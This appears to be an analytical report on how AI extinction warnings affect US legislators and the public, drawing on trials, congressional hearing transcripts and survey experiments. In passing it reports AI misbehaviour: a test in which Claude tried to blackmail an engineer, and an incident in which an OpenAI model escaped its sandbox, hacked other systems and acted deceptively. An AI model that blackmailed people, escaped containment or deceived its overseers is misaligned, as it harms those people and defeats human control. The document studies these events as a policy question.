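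About 32% of municipalities in the control group did. Attending the session raised the figure by an estimated 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points (standard error 5.3). Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was closer to four points.

Other results make the estimate more believable. Hjort and colleagues got nearly the same figure from tax officials as from mayors, although the officials had less reason to exaggerate. Both groups also gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work. The session had no effect on the use of online procurement, which it did not cover, so the interviewees were probably not just trying to make their municipality look good.

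It is less clear that the research findings themselves were responsible. Some mayors may have adopted the letters because the idea was new to them, and others because respected universities and a trusted association of municipalities seemed to recommend it. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the findings might have worked just as well.

### Why a warning may work differently

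Some of the outcomes in these experiments are much closer to a change in policy than others, so ranking the effects by size would be a mistake.

| Experiment | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Clicking on AI material, or signing up for or attending a webinar | 30% more engagement than the control group |
| Crowley and colleagues | Introducing a child or family bill that mentions research | 23% more offices than in the control group |
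| Zelizer | Cosponsoring a bill | From 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Hjort and colleagues | Sending tax reminder letters | From about 32% to 42%, if the mayor attended |

Even bills that gain cosponsors often don't become law. Only six of the 16 bills in Zelizer's study reached the floor of the House. One that failed would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the credit limit on a state scholarship. It was popular and easy to understand, but Zelizer thinks it probably failed because it would have cost more than $200,000 a year. Legislation to slow AI development or require expensive tests would involve much larger costs and face organised opposition.

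Reminder letters avoided most of these problems, which is partly why Hjort and colleagues chose them. The letters were cheap and not obviously controversial. Mayors had already said they wanted more tax revenue, so they only had to believe that the letters would help, and the instructor could show them trials from several countries.

A witness who warns about extinction has to persuade legislators that AI could cause it, that the danger is large enough to justify acting now, and that a particular law would reduce it. No witness can cite a trial on any of these points. AI has never caused an extinction, so estimates of the risk rest on arguments, expert judgment and the behavior of existing systems. If legislators resemble the Brazilian officials, who gave more weight to larger studies, many will discount such evidence.

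A legislator who votes for a law meant to prevent human extinction will also probably never know whether it was needed, whereas a mayor can check the next year's tax receipts. Opponents can point to the law's costs as soon as it takes effect.

There are some reasons to be more optimistic about warnings. The Brazilian officials responded to sample size less than statistical theory recommends, so policymakers may demand less evidence than researchers expect. The flawed veterans bill suggests that legislators can respond to bad news when a simple response is available, in that case not signing. A witness can also pair a frightening claim with an inexpensive proposal, such as a rule that AI companies must report serious accidents. A legislator can find out what such a rule would cost and whether companies in other industries comply with similar ones, even though no trial can show that it prevents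 extinction.

All of this is inferred from experiments on other topics. None of them compared a warning with evidence about a remedy, and they differed in too many other ways, including the country, the messenger and the outcome measured, to show which feature explains their different results.

### The missing trial

No known trial has randomly assigned legislators to hear that AI could cause human extinction, and no randomised trial of any kind on legislators and AI appears to have been run since the 2021 emails. Surveys are also rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of what US policymakers think about AI, which surveyed 690 local officials.

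Researchers have tested extinction warnings on the general public, who, unlike legislators, do not have to write bills or answer to lobbyists. The closest experiment with an elite audience is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four passages. One was a summary of fears about AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a vivid scenario of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. A third covered the dangers of other technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention extinction. Many AI experts will have met the arguments before, but the same design would work with legislators.

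Campaigners already give many such briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes ControlAI's experience, but without a control group we can't tell what those lawmakers would have done without a briefing. A campaign that cannot meet every lawmaker at once could choose at random whom to meet first, then compare the lawmakers it has briefed with those still waiting.

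To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Zelizer's, a trial comparing two separate groups would need about 515 legislators in each, for a total nearly twice the number of voting members of Congress. Zelizer managed with 76 because he could brief the same person on some bills and not on others. That design would be difficult to use with extinction warnings, since a legislator who has heard one will remember it when considering every other AI bill. Legislators would also talk to one another, so some of the control group would hear the claim secondhand, which would shrink the measured effect. State legislatures are a much better place for such a trial because they have about 7,300 members across 50 states.

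## Transcripts of AI hearings: how catastrophic claims were made and answered, 2023 to 2026

In hearings since 2023, some legislators responded to an extinction warning by following up on it, some recast it as a worry they already had, and many changed the subject. Their responses are a better guide to which parts of a warning they found useful than to what they believed, since a member with a few minutes to speak may have a bill to promote or an industry at home to defend.

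### Altman's worst fear

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience known for criticising current AI methods, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

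In his opening statement, Altman said that AI created "serious risks" and suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability, but he did not mention extinction. It came up only because the chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, read out an older remark in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Blumenthal then told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and described that effect as his own biggest nightmare.

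Altman went along with this and talked about jobs. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature" and predicted that future jobs would be better than today's. Montgomery described IBM's training programmes. Marcus went back to the original question. He doubted that unemployment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is".

Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He didn't explain how it could go wrong, and Blumenthal thanked him without asking him to.

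The next senators mostly asked about problems they were already working on. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether campaigns could use language models to manipulate voters. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether OpenAI had trained a music model on Garth Brooks songs. Amy Klobuchar, who had just introduced a bill on political advertisements, asked about false information on polling places.

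Dick Durbin, the chair of the full committee, came closest to following up. He repeated Altman's phrase "quite wrong" and Marcus's warning that AI threatened democracy, then asked which government agency could respond. Marcus recommended a new Cabinet-level organisation and an international agency. Altman agreed that some global body was needed and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

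Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, went further and proposed an agency that could issue licenses to AI companies and take them away. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery opposed a new agency, though she accepted that some AI tools might need a license. Graham's argument had started with a mother who could not sue a social media platform after bullying on it led to her child's death, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He also compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a license, but did not suggest that AI could kill everyone.

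Senators could therefore arrive at one of the strongest proposals for controlling AI without discussing extinction. Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham and Chris Coons of Delaware all said or implied that Congress had failed to control social media and should not repeat the mistake. If Congress had passed a licensing law after this hearing, regret over social media would have explained it at least as well as Altman's fears.

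### Three scientists in July

The same subcommittee heard more direct warnings on July 25, 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said human-level AI might be only a few years away. Stuart Russell of Berkeley focused on control. In his written statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

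People already worried about extinction were pleased with the result. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that its writer expected to collect a handful of quotations and found far more. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, commended the witnesses and members for a "substantive discussion of existential risks".

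Press releases from two senators' offices, a fair indication of what the senators wanted constituents to remember, led with subjects other than extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, highlighted his warning to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it", but put election security first among the topics. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chain security and the offshoring of jobs. Hawley had also entered into the record a newspaper article about the toll on workers who clean up ChatGPT's content, according to the U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.*

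Blumenthal did seem to change his mind about whether a regulatory agency was needed. In his opening statement in May, he called for testing, disclosure and liability but did not propose an agency. In July he said he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency" (quoted in Godsoe, *US Senate pt. II*). This fits the deliberation theory, in which arguments change how members understand a problem. But Graham, Altman and Marcus had all endorsed an agency in May, so the July warnings may have had little effect on his view.

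Blumenthal was much less open to slowing AI down. Earlier that year, Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. With both men in front of him, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Yet he thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away".

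### Assumptions behind the questions

Rachel Leach sees Blumenthal's answer as part of a pattern. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, she read the transcripts of all six "Oversight of AI" hearings, coded passages by theme, and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated.

One belief is that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer. Even Russell, who was there to warn about losing control, valued the technology at $14 quadrillion or more. Another is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. The last, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building AI that serves the country's values and interests. Coons, for example, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values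 of its Communist Party.

A senator who thinks that AI will cure cancer, that nobody can stop it and that China will build it anyway may still support safety tests, but has little reason to support a pause. If many senators hold these beliefs, an extinction warning can achieve less.

Leach is openly critical of the industry. She draws on the linguist Emily Bender's work on "AI hype" and argues that the hearings neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage. She set out to find ideas that favored the industry and gives examples without counting how often they occurred, so her study is good evidence that these ideas came up in the hearings, but not that they dominated.

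Leach's examples are also weak evidence that senators learned these beliefs from witnesses. One is Durbin's description of AI's potential as "enormous". The official transcript shows that he said this in his opening statement in May 2023, before any witness had testified, though he may have heard it from companies in private. At the same hearing, Altman agreed with Graham that a regulator should be able to put an AI company out of business, although Leach writes that Altman was unwilling to consider regulation that would limit the companies' power.

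Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her figures are inconsistent. Her methods section counts 21 witnesses, while her analysis says that industry representatives made up ten of 16. The list in her appendix has 21 names:

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
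| No technology industry label | 8 |

Industry's share was between 38% and 62%, depending on whether the middle two groups count as industry. The higher figure includes Bengio, whom most people would call an academic. Three of the eight in the first row ran small companies and testified about election deepfakes. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong, but even 38% is several times the usual corporate share of witnesses in Congress, which Ban and colleagues put at slightly over 8%.

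### A dissent at the "doomsday" forum

In late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised a series of private forums on AI outside the committee system. The December 6 forum was about "doomsday scenarios". The public record consists of the participants' written statements, so it doesn't show what senators asked.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticised extinction warnings in her statement. Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, listed accidents, misuse and an upset to the balance of nuclear deterrence as ways that very advanced AI could hypothetically cause extinction. She objected mainly to phrases such as "God-like AI", which she argued made the debate more polarised and got in the way of serious work on the risks.

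She compared the warnings to earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, and AI researchers have no comparable natural experiment.

Omaar wrote that experts disagreed about the risk and that policymakers could not know who was right. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and plan whom to alert if someone built it.

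This would be much cheaper than licensing and would restrict no company, so a legislator unsure about extinction could easily support it. Someone who thinks AGI might escape human control would object that a warning issued after someone has built it could come too late.

### Altman changes his position

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race on May 8, 2025, Altman and executives from Microsoft and the computing companies AMD and CoreWeave urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift for some of them. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi), collects Altman's statements on regulation, which differ sharply from what he said in 2023.

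| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Proposed licensing and testing for powerful models | Called requirements for vetting or approval before release "disastrous" |
| Government's role | Supported an agency that could issue and revoke licenses | Said federal technical standards were unnecessary but could be helpful |
| Main concern | The technology could go "quite wrong" | Regulation could "go too far" |

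Altman told Senator Brian Shatz of Hawaii that he still supported some regulation but had grown more afraid of its going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". Mowshowitz suspects that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the mood in Washington. By then, Donald Trump had returned to the presidency and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was contrasting American freedom with European "command and control". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Altman's change was sincere, but it meant that a senator who wanted licensing in 2025 could no longer say that the head of the best-known AI company agreed.

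Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk at the hearing and none of existential risk. The closest in his account was a joke by Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, who said the testimony would help him sleep better because he had been worried about "Terminator and Skynet coming after us". Sheehy then gave each witness five words to say what the government should do to win the AI race.

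### Superintelligence at a hearing on China

The next month, members of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party discussed loss of control at much greater length, though their hearing was about why American AI had to lead and most of the questions concerned China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in Congress's history. Both men think AI could be catastrophic, so they may have been quick to notice remarks about loss of control.

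Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told lawmakers that there were two races, one with China for economic and military power and another to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He said the second race set "humanity against time". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that companies could build AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient", because the United States also had to get safety right.

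Several members addressed the danger itself. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said that Anthropic published such findings and that testing could help. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" and announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, raised superintelligence at the end of her allotted time, which left no time for an answer.

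In these questions, members engaged more with the idea of losing control than senators did in the first hour or so of the May 2023 hearing. The witnesses probably weren't the only reason. By 2025 members could ask about specific experiments, as Dunn did when he asked about published tests, and it is easier to question a witness about a blackmail experiment than about a general statement that things could go quite wrong.

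Members who took superintelligence seriously drew different conclusions from it. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, and asked Clark about a new Manhattan Project. Convincing a member that superintelligence is close can make him more determined that the United States build it first.

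Representative Johnson asked whether there was a trade-off between safety and speed. Clark compared safety research to airbags and seat belts, which he said had helped to sell more cars. His answer made it easier to avoid choosing between the two. Mowshowitz thinks Clark held back what he knew about the dangers. The comparison leaves out the hard case, in which the only safe choice is to wait while a competitor goes ahead.

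### Two events that were not hearings

Two House Oversight subcommittees held a roundtable on AI on April 16, 2026. The chair, Missouri Republican Eric Burlison, called it an "informal discussion" and said it would focus on how America could beat its rivals, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). The seven guests included a manufacturing lobbyist and the chief technology officer of John Deere, but no one from a company that builds the most advanced models.

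Extinction still came up when Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by Representative Dave Min's office. Atkinson still wanted the federal government to fund AI safety research. Beall, who had warned about superintelligence ten months earlier, told members that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security.

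Crane asked the roundtable's guests directly about destruction, whereas a senator in May 2023 had turned a question about extinction into one about jobs. The guests mostly talked about something else. Crane may not have needed an expert to raise the subject first. Anthropic had recently said it was restricting access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and many members at the roundtable were worried about that.

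Members had other concerns too. One asked about federal workers who gave sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography, and a third about military systems that might refuse to kill on moral grounds. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on his constituents.

Two weeks later, on April 29, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a 75-minute public discussion at the Capitol on extinction risk and international cooperation. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), called it a public meeting that Sanders convened and chaired. An AI-generated Citizen Portal article, *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), wrongly described it as a hearing of the Senate committee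 on health, education, labor and pensions. Sanders was the committee's senior minority member and did not control its schedule. In March he had written to the chair, Bill Cassidy, to ask for a hearing with Jeff Bezos (Sanders, *Letter to Cassidy re Bezos*, 2026).

Sanders could choose every speaker, whereas a committee hearing might well have included someone like Omaar or Atkinson to disagree. All four of his speakers agreed that prominent warnings were not exaggerated, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thought the risk from unregulated development was probably much higher than 20%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, compared building superintelligence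 to "summoning an alien species", as Responsible Statecraft reported.

Two of the speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined from China, and Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including Chinese scientists, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if Trump could meet Xi Jinping, American and Chinese scientists could meet too.

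Sanders said at the event that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. That is unfair, given the July 2023 hearing. But he used the warnings to argue for a policy that senators at the earlier hearings had not stressed. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, published on May 11, he urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior. He later planned a private briefing for senators in September.

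### The Banking Committee in June 2026

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI on June 11, 2026. The day before, Anthropic had proposed letting the government "block or deter" the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*). At the hearing, however, the committee's two leaders concentrated on money and China.

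The chair, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, asked in his opening statement whether AI could help a family get a mortgage or protect an older person from fraud. He also wanted the world to rely on American technology, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, warned that AI companies' debts could cause a financial crash like that of 2008, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Neither Scott's opening statement nor Warren's remarks and questions mentioned extinction or loss of human control.

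China was an issue on which the parties could agree. Warren asked David Feith, a former National Security Council official, whether Congress should pass three bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China or track smuggled chips. He said yes and praised their bipartisan support. She then asked Scott to schedule a mark-up that month. No extinction warning in these hearings led to such a direct request for a committee vote. Warren already had the text of the bills, cosponsors from both parties and a witness who supported all three bills.

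The four witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, according to the committee's hearing notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). None represented a university, which fits Dye's finding that academics lose ground to other experts as a subject becomes familiar, although a banking committee probably would not have called AI safety researchers anyway.

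### Do warnings serve the companies?

At the May 2023 hearing, Durbin said he could not remember large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". One explanation is that warnings help the companies that give them. An executive who says his product could threaten humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. Large companies can afford licensing more easily than small ones. Senators who spend time on a future catastrophe also have less time for copyright or for chatbots that harm children now.

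Marcus, sitting beside Altman, questioned the companies' motives. He told senators that their preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and that the sums of money at stake were "mindboggling". At the 2025 House hearing, Iowa Republican Ashley Hinson noted that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark didn't really address the question, answering that Anthropic's goal was to "Win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

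Altman's change of position supports part of the objection. He endorsed licensing when senators wanted it and opposed similar checks once the people in charge no longer wanted them. But if frightening legislators were reliably good for business, he would have had good reason to keep doing it in 2025. Companies seem to emphasise danger or competition depending on the audience, which is a reason to discount both messages.

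The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that people with nothing to sell give them too. Russell and Bengio did so in July 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists several former insiders who testified before the Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, 2024. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that many people inside the leading companies took the possibility of human extinction seriously. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had left because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about AGI. Toner and Saunders were criticising a company they had left, so it is hard to see their testimony as marketing for it.

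This is a good answer to the claim that extinction warnings are only a sales pitch, but it doesn't show that the warnings are right. Academics can gain attention and research funding from an alarming subject, and former employees may have grievances or still own shares. Other independent experts, including Leach, think the hearings paid too little attention to harms that AI is already causing.

Legislators can also ask how much a proposal would burden the person making it. A license that the government can revoke would be a real burden on OpenAI, even if it hurt smaller rivals more. Legislators can ask the same question of witnesses who play down the danger or call AI unstoppable. Dally told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, and his employer sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models.

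## Survey experiments: what extinction warnings do to concern, support and trust

Researchers know much more about how the public responds to extinction warnings than about how legislators do. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different messages and then ask them all the same questions. Extinction warnings make people more worried about extinction and, in one study, more willing to support regulation. These results seem to conflict with researchers' rankings of arguments by how well they move people to act, in which extinction comes last.

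### The distraction argument

One common objection to extinction warnings is that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, and so has Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote it out as premises and a conclusion so that they could check each step. (Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction, though some writers include a permanent collapse of civilisation.)

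In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for self-regulation. It also helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the talk causes these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the warnings. Academics and members of civil society groups with no product to sell joined executives in signing the best-known statement on extinction risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, critics have offered little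 of the evidence of cause and effect that their argument needs.

People who make the distraction argument often assume that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about discrimination or jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this assumption with about 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

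The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about biased decisions and job losses than about extinction, whatever they had read, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes summarised the catastrophic scenarios online as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, calls that phrase totally inappropriate but points out that any bias it reveals would have favoured the opposite result.

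This is strong evidence against the psychological version of the distraction argument, at least for people who read a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues list, because those concern companies and governments. A senator can stay worried about biased hiring software and still use a committee's only AI hearing of the month to discuss superintelligence. Altman's warning at the May 2023 hearing did not stop senators from asking about elections and music copyright, which offers some reassurance. But nobody has measured whether extinction warnings reduce the committee time or staff that Congress devotes to other AI problems.

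### Fear and hope

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by stressing a threat. Psychologists have studied such messages for decades, mostly in public health. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by a modest 0.29 or so standard deviations. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the threat. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

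In her master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

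The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), the share of people rating existential risk at 7 rose from 2% to 9%, while the share rating it at 1 fell to a third of the control group's. The fear article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause on some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among people who had read the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hope works better than fear, although a summary on the forum where Roniger posted her results says that hope worked best. A hopeful message might do well because people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, and the hope article did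 more to convince readers that it would be. Readers also found the fear article less credible. Still, greater fear was associated with more support for regulation, so a frightening but credible message that offers a workable remedy might do better than any of the three articles.

Roniger acknowledges that she wrote the articles herself, used only one for each emotion, and tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Some feature of the hope article other than its tone, such as a well-chosen example of a safety measure, could explain its results.

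Other tests have no control group. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* used a similar design with American and Dutch participants, who answered questions before and after the same material. Participants in such studies can usually guess what the researcher hopes to find. Some will report a change of mind to be helpful, and without a control group researchers cannot tell how many.

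### Ranking the arguments

Campaigners want to know which argument to use. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. A message chosen equally often as most and least compelling scores zero. Messages about jobs got the highest average score, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk got the lowest. They conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

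The method cannot support that conclusion, because it only compares messages with one another and had no control group that saw no message. Respondents who choose a best message must also choose a worst one, so some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. The extinction messages might have made people much more likely to contact their representative, but by less than the messages about jobs did.

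Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. The extinction theme may have scored low for a similar reason, or it may really be weak. It came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

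Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked above messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. If these rankings apply to speeches as well as slogans, a witness before a Republican-led committee might do better with a warning about biological attacks, like Amodei's in July 2023, than with one about AI escaping human control.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain extinction's weak results with three ideas from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. Their survey tested none of these explanations. The first also fits poorly with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger, in which reading about extinction made people more worried about it. People defending themselves against thoughts of death would be expected to dismiss the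 message.

Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial, dated March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and researchers measured how willing they were to act. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) reports that the trial tested 11 arguments. Environmental harm moved people most, scoring 100 on the trial's index. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and extinction, which came last, 14.

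An index that scores the top argument at 100 shows the order of the arguments and the relative distances between them, but not how many more people would act after reading one argument instead of another. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured behavior as well as stated intentions. If each person read one argument, only about 315 people read each one. With groups that small, a difference of less than about seven percentage points in the share who signed could easily be due to chance.

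Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so this may only mean that people who are ready to protest get angry more easily. If anger does cause action, it would help explain the ranking. A company that uses up a town's water is a more obvious target for anger than extinction, a future event that many people could cause and nobody wants.

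The lab and its partners have an interest in the result. Eubanks runs the Climate Emergency Fund, which had put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centers and AI. The lab named the same fund among its recent donors in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund appeal for money to study AI campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues work for a foundation, a think tank and a communications agency that want to influence policy or opinion. However, most of them want governments to address extinction risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope that extinction would come last, as it did for two separate teams using different methods in different countries.

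### A real incident

In the summer of 2026, the American opinion research firm Engagious tested whether people could come to see catastrophic AI risk as plausible. It ran dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no client, but the firm wrote the main script to build support for safety rules. It also tested an opposing script.

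In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that people now saw as real the dangers they had dismissed as fearmongering in July.

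Focus groups are small, and nobody assigned people at random to hear one script or the other. The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. So the incident may explain only part of the result. But the result is consistent with the 2025 House hearing, where a member asked about Claude's blackmail test.

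*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read stories about AI harms. Every story increased concern, but stories about individual victims increased it more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A warning about extinction has no individual victim yet. Neither does an account of a model breaking out of a test, but it gives the listener a specific event to picture.

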